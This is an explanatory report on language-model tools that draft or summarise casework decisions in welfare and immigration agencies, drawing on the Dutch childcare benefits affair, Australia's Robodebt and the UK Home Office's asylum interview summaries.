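# Language model assistants that draft casework decisions in welfare and immigration agencies

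## How a casework decision is made and where a language model enters

Welfare and immigration agencies decide large numbers of individual claims. For each claim, an official applies rules to one person's circumstances and grants or refuses something that person needs, such as unemployment benefit, food assistance, a visa or protection from persecution. This official is a caseworker, though agencies also use the terms adjudicator, examiner, decision-maker, officer and referee.

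Some agencies now give their caseworkers language models, which are AI systems trained on text that write new text based on an instruction and the documents supplied with it. The model can draft an interview summary, a list of questions for the applicant, a letter, or a full decision. The caseworker can accept, edit or reject the draft, and a person signs the result.

The public case for these tools relies heavily on the argument that if a person signs a decision, a person made it. How far this is true depends on where in the process the draft arrives and on what the caseworker still reads first-hand.

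### Two claims from application to appeal

Suppose a care worker in Colorado quits her job and claims unemployment insurance. Suppose also that a man in Britain asks for asylum, saying that police in his home country detained him after a protest.

The care worker starts by filing a claim that explains how and why she left her job. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in Colorado, where the caseworker mainly has to establish whether she earned enough in the relevant period and whether she left through no fault of her own. The agency also notifies her employer, who may dispute her version. The man starts with a short interview about his identity, his journey and, in outline, what he fears. At this stage, software does mostly clerical work, such as turning scanned forms into text or translating a document.

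At the evidence stage, the care worker's claim rests on forms from both sides. The asylum applicant may have no documents, so his main evidence is a long interview, often through an interpreter, and its transcript. A language model can summarise that transcript. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) ranks nine uses of AI in benefits work by their probable influence on the outcome, from basic process automation up to fully automatic decisions, and places summarising and translating documents third from the bottom. That seems about right for the care worker's forms but too low for an asylum interview, because the transcript is close to being the whole case and a caseworker who reads only the summary is judging different evidence from what the applicant gave.

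The caseworker then asks follow-up questions. If the care worker mentions in passing that her shifts were short-staffed and unsafe, the caseworker has to find out whether those worries meet the legal test for leaving a job, and the exchange with her and her employer can take weeks. Magesh and colleagues found that many Colorado caseworkers kept private banks of stock questions, some of them in Excel, which they searched, pasted and edited by hand. The researchers built a tool, which they later tested in a randomised trial, that suggests topics from the initial claim (such as "accusation of falling asleep on night shift") and then drafts questions on the topics the caseworker picks. In an asylum claim, most of the questioning happens in the interview, so a model would help by proposing questions beforehand or pointing out gaps afterwards. A missed question matters a good deal in both claims,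 because people who handle the case later won't find the answer in the file.

The caseworker then makes findings of fact, such as whether the woman warned her manager before she quit or whether the police detained the man. The asylum finding often depends on whether the man is credible, so the caseworker checks whether his account is consistent and whether it fits information about his country. A model can list apparent inconsistencies across a long transcript. The list is useful, but it comes close to being a finding that he isn't credible, and some of the inconsistencies may be an interpreter's mistakes, which can look the same as lies.

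Applying the rules to those facts is hard because there are so many rules. Colorado's labour and employment code runs to nearly 400,000 words, and Magesh and colleagues retell the story of a Californian adjudicator who still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years. Policy search is therefore an obvious use for a language model. According to StateTech (2026), Ohio's unemployment agency used commercial models to produce a streamlined version of its adjudication manual, and an official estimated that this cut staff research time by roughly 30%. Another tool, a chatbot for benefits caseworkers, answers their questions directly and cites sources that people have vetted. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that it raised caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40% in a randomised trial, with the largest gains on the hardest scenarios, though usage tended to decline. Nava,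 the company that built the chatbot, says the 125 caseworkers in the trial worked through hypothetical client questions, which is a different task from deciding a claim. Policy search can also produce serious errors. New York City's public chatbot told landlords that they could reject tenants with federal housing vouchers, an error that Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) cite in *Evaluation as Due Process* along with other failures of government automation.

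A model can also propose the outcome of a case. Martin and colleagues rank this "preliminary decision" eighth on their nine-step scale, one step below a machine deciding alone.

### What the written reasons are for

Once the caseworker has decided a case, the agency has to explain the decision and send it to the applicant. A language model can write the reasons and the letter in seconds, and busy offices are probably most tempted to use it for this.

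Reasons matter most in an adverse decision, such as a refusal, a cut in benefit or a demand for repayment. If the letter says the care worker lost because she never raised the staffing problem with her employer, she knows what to contest and can look for the text message in which she did raise it. A letter that says only that she does not meet the requirements gives her nothing specific to answer. An asylum refusal helps the man in the same way if it sets out which parts of his account the caseworker accepted and which she rejected.

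The appeal then starts from those reasons. The care worker or her employer can take the case to a hearing before an administrative law judge, and the man can appeal to an independent tribunal. Some appeal bodies hear the evidence afresh, but even there the original reasons tend to determine what is disputed. A court on judicial review looks mainly at the reasons. In US unemployment insurance, federal and state quality teams also audit a random set of decisions each quarter, checking that the law was applied correctly and the reasoning is adequate.

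Two old cases show how much money can depend on telling claimants their rights and the reasons for a decision. GAO's *Federal Workers' Compensation* (2008), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog of the scheme for injured federal employees, describes a claimant who received over $29,000 in back compensation because the office had moved to end the benefits without a notice explaining the claimant's rights. In another case, an examiner stopped payments because the claimant had turned down a job. The appeal showed that the job violated the claimant's medical restrictions, and the underpayment came to more than $83,000. It is hard to see how the claimant could have won that appeal without knowing that the job offer was the reason payments stopped.

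A caseworker who has to write out why she is refusing a claim will sometimes notice that her reasons don't hold up. That check may be lost when a language model drafts the reasons, because it can write fluent reasons for either outcome. If the caseworker decides first and the model writes the explanation afterwards, the letter may give plausible reasons that were not the basis for the decision, and the applicant will then contest the wrong reasons on appeal.

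### Terms for what can go wrong

Invented content, often called hallucination, is a statement in a draft that the case file does not support. For example, the asylum summary records two arrests when the man described one.

An omission is a relevant fact in the file that the draft leaves out. For example, a summary of the care worker's claim might omit the message she sent her manager. Omissions are the harder of these errors to catch because the draft contains no suspicious sentence for a reviewer to check against the file. To find the missing fact, the reviewer has to read the file itself, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

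Anchoring is the pull of a first answer on a later judgement, even when the person judging could have reached a view alone. For example, a caseworker reads a draft finding that the applicant is not credible, then goes through the transcript herself and gives his muddled dates more weight than she otherwise would. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants, as when she signs a refusal without opening the policy paragraph it cites. A rule that caseworkers must open every citation would address this example of automation bias but not the anchoring.

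In human review, a caseworker checks a draft decision before it takes effect, for instance by comparing each ground of refusal with the transcript. Agencies often call this "human in the loop", a phrase that covers anything from an hour with the file to a single click. Magesh and colleagues note the fear that the human becomes a "mere functionary".

### Fixed rules and risk scores

Governments automated casework long before language models existed, and the older systems fail in different ways.

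Fixed-rule automation applies a formula. Under the federal workers' compensation scheme, a married claimant's benefit drops from three-quarters of salary to two-thirds if the claimant divorces and has no other dependents. A program can apply that rule and will give the same answer every time for the same facts. If the programmer gets the rule wrong, every case the rule covers comes out wrong, but somebody can find the faulty line of code and work out who was affected.

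A risk score estimates how likely something is, typically fraud, and agencies use it to choose whom to investigate. It contains no reasons that a claimant could read and answer. The danger grows when an agency treats a flagged case as proven. Michigan's automated fraud detection system accused nearly 40,000 unemployment applicants, and Ho and colleagues give its error rate as 93%.

A language model's draft is prose about one person. Its mistakes can vary with the case and the wording of the request, so correcting one draft tells the agency little about the next. The mistakes also appear in sentences that read well. But a caseworker can check a draft against the file line by line, which isn't possible with a bare score. Ho and colleagues describe three waves of AI in US state benefit systems: fraud detection, then chatbots, then help with adjudication. Drafting tools belong to the third. Real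 systems can mix the types, so what a product gives the caseworker is more informative than its label.

### Why agencies want drafting tools

Agencies turn to language models mostly because they have too many cases and too few experienced staff. During the pandemic, state unemployment agencies in the US received up to 33 times their normal volume of claims. Ho and colleagues mention one state that estimated it needed at least three times its staff but grew by only 42%. For much of 2020, more than a third of applicants waited over a month for their money. Martin and colleagues report that the share of timely payments fell from 97% to below 60%, while Magesh and colleagues report a fall from 90% to 52%. Both cite the Labor Department's timeliness reports, so the figures may differ because they use different months or deadlines.

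Staffing problems have continued since the pandemic. FRAC (2026), a US anti-hunger organisation, lists staff shortages and early retirements among the causes of errors in food assistance. New caseworkers take a long time to learn what to ask, and a tool that gives them a decent first draft could shorten that time. But FRAC puts botched launches of new eligibility software at the top of its list, and says the largest jumps in error often follow them.

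GAO found that none of the 21 performance goals for federal workers' compensation offices dealt with preventing or detecting wrong payments, and most concerned speed or getting people back to work. Nearly twenty years later, Magesh and colleagues attended vendor demonstrations that focused almost entirely on processing speed. One state agency has claimed that its system taught itself all of the state's eligibility rules and cleared a massive backlog in a month. Even if the system did clear the backlog, that would not be evidence that its decisions were right.

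### How often caseworkers err without the tools

A drafting tool that makes mistakes might still be an improvement, because caseworkers make mistakes too. Any fair test needs a figure for how often they do so without the tool. Magesh and colleagues open their paper with two such figures for US programmes, but both measure something narrower than they first appear to.

The Colorado paper states that 44% of denials in SNAP, the food assistance programme formerly known as food stamps, are incorrect. That figure is the national rate for fiscal year 2022 in the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. It covers cases in which a state denied, ended or suspended benefits, and it counts any error in the decision, procedure, notice or timing, so a correct denial with a confusing letter is included. For fiscal 2023, when the overall rate was 44.5%, the agency published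 a breakdown showing that the decision itself was inaccurate in 17% of cases, while 18% of notices were inaccurate and 15% were not specific, clear or understandable. This supports the claim that about one in six of these decisions was wrong in substance. Martin and colleagues, all five of whom also worked on the Colorado paper, described the problem more accurately in 2024 as denials that were incorrect or lacked proper notice.

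One in six still means that many households wrongly lose help with food, and the rate has barely changed since. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) reports an overall rate of 43.81% for fiscal 2024, with state rates ranging from 7% in South Dakota to 82% in Georgia.

SNAP's better-known figure, the payment error rate, was 10.62% for fiscal 2025 (USDA, 2026). It would be a poor way to judge a tool that drafts refusals, because it measures wrong amounts paid to households on the programme and leaves out eligible households that the state turned away (FRAC, 2026).

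The other figure in the Colorado paper is an error rate of 20 to 40% in the Labor Department's workers' compensation system. This seems to come from the GAO audit. The programme tolerated errors in up to 20% of payments, and five of the six district offices that it reviewed in fiscal 2006 exceeded that limit, one of them with a rate of 43%. These errors concern the amount of a payment, and they include payments whose files lacked supporting documents. An internal audit from the same year found calculation errors in about 14% of initial payments and too little information in examiners' files to verify another 14%. The figures are two decades old, so they are weak evidence about the programme today. They are still relevant to human review, because the errors got through even though the rules already required an experienced examiner to certify the first payment on every claim before it went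 out.

"Better than a human" is therefore an ambiguous standard. An agency could greatly reduce its 44% rate by sending prompt, clear, well-drafted letters and still refuse as many eligible people as before. The result also depends on which human work the tool is compared with. In the Colorado trial, the tool compared well with past casework but did no better than unaided caseworkers in the same trial. None of these American rates can be applied to asylum, where British decisions have their own quality problems.

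A language model may change the pattern of errors even if the error rate stays the same. Magesh and colleagues use the phrase "benefits roulette" for a system in which the result depends on which caseworker picks up the file. If every caseworker starts from the same model's draft, results should depend less on the caseworker. But a fact that the model tends to omit will then be missing from every caseworker's draft, so getting a different caseworker is less likely to help an applicant whose case depends on that fact.

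## Two earlier failures: the Dutch childcare benefits affair and Robodebt

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority used a risk score. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the welfare agency used a fixed rule. Neither system involved a language model. Both agencies demanded large repayments from people who often owed little or nothing, and both governments are still paying compensation in late 2026. Inquiries, courts and regulators have documented in unusual detail how each system worked and what staff could do about its output.

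### How the Dutch model selected families

Dutch parents who work can claim an allowance towards the cost of childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance, based on the parents' estimate of their income and hours, and settles the account afterwards. Mistakes are common, and a mistake is weak evidence of fraud.

The authority scored applications with a risk classification model. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) defines this as a system for rating applications by their risk of inaccuracy. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model used a few dozen indicators and learned from past examples of correct and incorrect applications which features tended to go with errors. A high score therefore meant that an application resembled earlier ones with errors, and did not indicate whether the parent had meant to cheat.

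The Amnesty researchers found that one of the features was whether someone had Dutch citizenship, as DutchNews (2021) reported. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had also kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which it should have deleted in 2014. In May 2018 it still held them for more than 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The regulator ruled that the tax authority had not needed to use nationality data to assess applications, hunt for organised fraud or score risk automatically, and it fined the finance ministry €2.75 million, as Enforcement Tracker records.

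Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes a "discriminatory loop". If officials check non-Dutch applicants more often, they find more of those applicants' mistakes. The model then trains on these mistakes and rates similar applicants as even riskier. Dutch applicants who make the same mistakes face fewer checks, so fewer of their mistakes enter the data.

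Low income had a similar effect. Of the 1,000 applications with the highest scores, 82.3% came from households with incomes below €20,000 a year, according to figures from the broadcaster RTL Nieuws cited in DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud*. This may be partly because poorer families receive larger allowances.

The tax authority also kept a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, for which the regulator later fined the ministry another €3.7 million. The list covered far more than childcare, though some parents in the affair were on it (DutchNews, 2022). Being on the list raised a parent's score in the childcare system, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, so an old suspicion, perhaps never tested, could become a reason for a new investigation.

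### What the employee knew

The model passed the highest-scoring applications to an employee, who had to review them by hand. It did not stop anyone's allowance by itself, and the employee's review was in principle a safeguard.

But Amnesty International found that the employee received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. She couldn't see whether the score came from a suspicious invoice, a low income or a foreign passport, so she couldn't tell if the reason was a bad one. She then asked the parents for contracts, invoices and proof of payment. Many parents later said the letters they received did not tell them which document was missing.

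The model was also only part of the affair. Fraud teams sometimes suspected a whole childcare agency and stopped the allowances of all the parents who used it, without using individual scores. The National Ombudsman criticised this treatment of 232 families in 2017, well before the affair became a national scandal.

### All-or-nothing recovery

Under the tax authority's reading of the law, small mistakes led to large repayments, so being wrongly selected for a check could do a parent much more harm than annoyance. Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 in a year. The allowance covers €10,000 and she must pay the other €2,000, but she can prove she paid only €1,500. If the allowance shrank in proportion to the costs she could prove, she would owe back about €420. The authority held that a parent who had not paid the full costs had no right to any allowance, so it would demand the whole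 €10,000.

Parents appealed, but for years they lost. The administrative law division of the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, interpreted the statute as requiring full recovery, whether or not the amount was proportionate. It changed this interpretation only in October 2019. In a review of its own rulings two years later, the division accepted that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long. The judges had no score to defer to and upheld the demands because they thought the law required it.

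In a memo of March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, advised that it had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice. Palmen is now the state secretary responsible for repairing the damage.

In December 2020, a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), which blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month. A second, broader inquiry found in 2024 that the tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and warned that the same thing could happen again, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

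### Who counts as a victim

The number of affected families has become harder to establish. Roughly 70,000 parents applied for compensation, and by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that at least 20,000 parents had been wrongly recognised and had each received €30,000 or more. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about the errors, and that genuine victims waited longer as a result. The ministry will not ask for the money back. If the sources are right, close to half of the recognised victims were not victims, though the people who made these assessments may also disagree about what the test should have been.

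Officials have finished nearly all the full assessments, according to the government's progress report for the first half of 2026, 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Most of the remaining work is compensation for further losses. One of the routes, run by a foundation, completes about 300 claims a month. Palmen told parliament that it would need to complete at least 675 a month for everyone entitled to extra compensation to have an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). On 2 December 2026 the Council of State concluded that it could not set a realistic deadline for decisions on claims for actual losses, according to Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026).

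The group may also grow. In a ruling published on 25 November, a court in The Hague held the State liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. Three members of parliament have asked the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

### How income averaging created debts

Robodebt ran in Australia from July 2015 to November 2019. Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office often had only the total an employer had paid someone over a year. The scheme's central step was to divide that total evenly across the fortnights. It then compared the result with what the person had reported.

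Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and lives on benefit for the other 13, and reports all of this correctly. The tax office records her income for the year as A$13,000, which the scheme divides by 26 to get A$500 a fortnight. She therefore appears to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefit and reported no earnings.

Suppose that her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. (The real formula was a little more complicated.) With the imaginary A$500 counted as income, she appears to have been overpaid by A$200 each fortnight, or A$2,600 over the 13. A 10% penalty brings the demand to A$2,860, although she actually owes nothing. The months when she worked don't offset this, because she received no benefit then.

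The arithmetic would have worked if the employer had reported the exact 13 fortnights of her job, but employers did not have to give dates more precise than the tax year. Averaging was also accurate for people who earned the same wage all year, but few people on income support do. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the data for the later public inquiry, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially prone to errors for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. He had warned about averaging in 2017, and recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* thinking that the government could not possibly have done it.

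### Staff checks and the burden of proof

The Department of Human Services compared tax data with welfare records before Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, described the older practice in an overview that appears in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Each year the department selected about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. The department could raise a debt only after this review.

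Robodebt treated a discrepancy almost as proof of overpayment, when it had previously been a reason to investigate. The plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years, and the savings depended on involving staff as little as possible. The department's letters told recipients to explain the discrepancy online, and designers deliberately left off the compliance team's phone number. If recipients didn't answer, or couldn't produce evidence that the system accepted, the system filled in the missing income figures by averaging and raised a debt.

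This put the burden of proof on people who were badly placed to meet it. Some had to account for wages from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed. Some letters went to old addresses, and people who never received them were given debts for failing to reply. Others confirmed online that the yearly total was right, as the letter asked, without any warning that the system would average it. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so recipients couldn't see the false assumption.

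The department had reason to expect this, because only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots. The full system went live in September 2016 without a proper evaluation of the pilots, and it was soon sending 20,000 notices a week. According to the Commission's overview, by late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

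Some staff saw the problem. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk that the department was asking officers to ignore evidence that no debt existed. She called this "a fraudulent act", quoted in The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The scheme ran for more than three years after her warning.

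### Legal advice and tribunal rulings

The Department of Human Services ran the payments and devised the scheme, while Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with legislation based on actual fortnightly income. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 accordingly noted that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed.

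The Commonwealth Ombudsman was one of several outside bodies that could have stopped the scheme. It investigated in 2017, after newspapers reported many plainly wrong debts. Social Services supplied a new in-house opinion that averaging was acceptable as a last resort, but the opinion cited no statute or case. When the Ombudsman pressed for the earlier advice, officials handed it over with an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman's April report treated the scheme's rules as consistent with the law, and ministers quoted it for years.

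Recipients were meanwhile winning at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The proper responses were to appeal, change the scheme or ask Parliament to change the law. Instead, Human Services did what the tribunal ordered in each case, found other evidence where it could, and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so a successful appeal did not help other recipients.

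In August 2018 an outside law firm advised the department in a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and the department never had the opinion finalised. When a recipient went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt to nil, hoping to end the case before a judge ruled. That September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, confirmed that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone.

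*Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme*, an article in Monash Lens, suggests automation bias as one reason so many people accepted the system's output. That may be true of some staff, but it is a poor explanation for senior officials who had legal advice. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Mark Withnell by intentionally misleading Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. The commission cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions to its investigators were not admissible in a criminal trial.

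### Refunds and settlements

Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures come from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia's judgment on the first settlement of a class action by recipients. The Royal Commission gives slightly lower totals. The government promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the rest, and it paid another A$112 million in the settlement.

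In 2021, the judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought incompetence was the more likely explanation. The Royal Commission then obtained thousands of documents that the recipients' lawyers had never seen. In its July 2023 report, the Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". With the new documents, recipients could also claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly abused their powers.

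In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million on top of the first. Beach (2026) noted in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that many deaths connected to the debts had been documented, and the settlement covers people who suffered psychiatric illness after such a death. Most claimants can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment, which may bring more. The court expected the last fixed payments by February 2027 and the last individually assessed ones by July 2028. A law that prevents the settlement money from reducing recipients' benefits took effect in September 2026, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

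### What Australia has changed in law

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, two of them directly about automated decisions. It asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework under which people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain in plain language how they use automation, and outside experts could examine the rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

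More than three years later, Australia has neither, though it has fixed much of what was wrong with the surrounding institutions and procedures. A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in 2024, and the same reform revived an expert council on administrative decisions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has carried out the recommendations on Cabinet proposals and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. These changes address the concealment, a large part of what went wrong.

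The main general change to the rules on automation is a transparency requirement that Parliament passed in 2024, which takes effect on 10 December 2026. Bodies covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions computer programs make, or substantially help to make, using personal information. A drafting tool could count as substantially helping to make a decision. But the policy would reveal only that the agency uses such a tool, so an applicant would not learn that it had drafted her refusal.

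Voluntary disclosure has not worked well. The Australian information commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed that they did so, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), Terry Carney, a former tribunal member whose criticism of Robodebt helped prompt the 2018 legal opinion, tests the reforms against an imagined flawed scheme. He begins by asking how citizens would discover that automation was involved.

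In July 2026 the government assigned its Attorney-General to develop the missing framework. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill in September, which Parliament has not passed. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require risk assessments, explanations to the people affected and human accountability, and would generally forbid agencies to automate discretionary judgements.

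Other legislation has moved the opposite way. A government bill on disability insurance lets computer systems make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion or forming a judgement. Edward Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, and a colleague objected that it did this in a sensitive area with very few safeguards, and wanted the bill to spell out which decisions are safe to automate (Santow and Sacher, 2026). The bill passed in August (Weisenberger, 2026, *Robodebt encore?*).

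Since November 2025, human assessors in aged care have collected information about an older person's needs, but a tool has set the level of funding, and the assessors cannot override it. The department has received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate has voted for a bill to restore the assessors' judgement, but the lower house had not yet passed it when iTnews reported on it.

### How far the lessons carry over to drafting tools

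Robodebt largely removed the human check. The usual lesson is that there should have been a human in the loop, as the lawyer Raymond Sun put it in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Every drafting tool meets that requirement, because a caseworker signs the result. The Dutch system also kept a human check, but that check failed to protect families.

The test is too easy to pass. In a manual version of Robodebt in 2015, officers handled cases by hand, but when a recipient did not reply they still relied on the tax data to raise a debt, so they made the same error more slowly. Before 2015, officers had protected people by doing work such as phoning the recipient and getting pay records from the employer. A drafting tool could leave caseworkers more time for this work, but it could also produce a decision that looks finished before anyone has done it. An agency that has already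 counted on the time saved will be tempted to accept such a decision.

The Dutch lesson applies less directly because a caseworker can check a draft's reasons against the file, while the Dutch employee saw only a score. But that employee opened every file knowing that the system had flagged it as suspicious. A draft that describes an asylum applicant as not credible creates the same expectation and supplies arguments for it. Explaining the scores to the Dutch employee would have revealed the use of the citizenship field, but it might also have made the other high scores more persuasive.

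Better checking would not have helped the mother who could prove only €1,500 of her €2,000. Her file was accurate, and the demand followed the courts' reading of the law. A language model working from those rulings would have drafted the same demand with correct citations, and a careful reviewer would have approved it. Agencies that check only whether a tool's drafts match the file and current policy would not detect this kind of injustice.

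Robodebt's shift in the burden of proof could recur in a less visible form. Recipients at least saw the income figure they had to disprove. An applicant may never see the interview summary that a caseworker relies on. If the software adds a second arrest that the applicant did not mention, he may have to answer for the resulting inconsistency. He can contest it only if the refusal letter mentions it.

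The two cases differ most in how errors are discovered and how a government can repair them. Robodebt's income averaging treated everyone alike, so journalists could explain it in a paragraph, one court declaration could cover hundreds of thousands of debts, and officials could look up who had paid. By the time of the first settlement, the Australian government had refunded A$707.9 million of the A$751 million. The Dutch government has had to examine families one at a time, because the harm came from a mixture of scores, suspicion of groups, individual reviews and strict debt recovery. The government is still examining cases seven years after the Council of State changed course, and it may have paid thousands of the wrong people.

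Errors in drafts would probably be closer to the Dutch case. Because they can differ from file to file, an agency could correct each one on appeal and leave the rest uncorrected, as Human Services did with its tribunal losses. Some errors would follow a pattern, for instance if a standing instruction led the model to list every inconsistency and leave out the applicant's explanations. Even then, the agency could find the people affected only by comparing old drafts with old files, and only if it had kept both.

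## The UK Home Office's AI summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has given its asylum caseworkers two tools that run on a language model. One summarises transcripts of applicants' interviews, and the other answers questions about conditions in their countries. The ministry published an evaluation of its pilots in 2025. Most of the public evidence on live use comes from Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that campaigns to ban AI from immigration decisions, and from two members of parliament who helped it question ministers.

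### What the tools produce

The summary tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, turns an interview transcript that can run to 50 pages or more into a short document for the caseworker. The search tool, Asylum Policy Search, is a chat window where a caseworker types a question. It finds and summarises passages from the Home Office's country policy notes and from its answers to individual queries about a country. The policy notes are themselves summaries of outside reports.

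The summary tool would outline the account of the man who says police detained him after a protest, and the search tool could describe how police in his country treat protesters. The two tools therefore cover most of what a caseworker uses to judge his credibility.

The Home Office has said publicly only that it uses "a Large Language Model", according to Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Slow AI newsletter, 2026). Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) identifies the model as GPT-4o, accessed through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. WIRED named the slightly older GPT-4, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Both models are old for late 2026, and a current one would probably make fewer errors. The ministry developed the tools with the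 company Methods Analytics, according to Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026).

The search tool reached all asylum caseworkers in July 2025, and the summary tool followed on 27 April 2026. Alex Norris, the asylum minister until July 2026, answered several questions about the tools on 28 April. He said in one answer that the summary tool had become operational the day before, and in another that it was not yet operational.

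Officially, the tools add to what caseworkers read and do not replace any of it. In *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer to Parliament, the minister stated that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes about a claimant before deciding. Anyone who uses the search tool must also open the full country note.

### The 2024 pilots

Between May and December 2024, the Home Office tried both tools on real claims, each in two decision-making units. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares caseworkers who had a tool with colleagues who did not.

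| | Summary tool | Search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot dates in 2024 | May to June, September to October | October to December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers in the comparison group | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |

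Caseworkers in both groups logged their own cases. Those who had the summaries spent 32% less time reviewing transcripts, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. Caseworkers with the search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision.

These are reasonable first estimates, but they could easily be too high. The Home Office chose the units because they were available, and it does not report assigning caseworkers to the groups at random. Caseworkers who know they are testing a time-saving tool may also log less time than they spent. The Home Office listed self-reporting and unrepresentative units among the pilots' limitations.

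Ministers cite the 23 minutes saved and also insist that caseworkers read every document. Illingworth argues that these claims conflict, because caseworkers saved that time on reviewing the transcript, and they save it only to the extent that they read the summary instead. This objection is strong, but part of the saving could be harmless, because a caseworker who interviewed an applicant three weeks ago may need only a reminder of what the applicant said. Pilot users did describe the summary as a refresher.

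The borders inspectorate (ICIBI) later surveyed caseworkers for *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026). Of the 252 who answered, 73% said they always or often used an "interview-decide" model, which appears to mean that the same person interviews the applicant and decides the claim. A caseworker who did not conduct the interview may first encounter the applicant's account through the summary, so the risk of anchoring on it is greater.

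In the survey after the pilot, 77% of the 26 respondents felt that the summary helped them understand a case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using the tool, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. The Home Office also reported that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. That figure probably comes from the same 26 responses, in which case it represents six people. Ministers and campaigners have since quoted the percentage without the number of people. Only six of the 45 caseworkers in the second phase answered the survey, and the Home Office excluded their responses.

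Users were a little more confident in the search tool. They said it gave enough information and references for 82% of queries, and 79% of survey respondents trusted it to represent the country notes accurately. But only 54% said they would keep using it, and some saw no advantage over searching the notes themselves.

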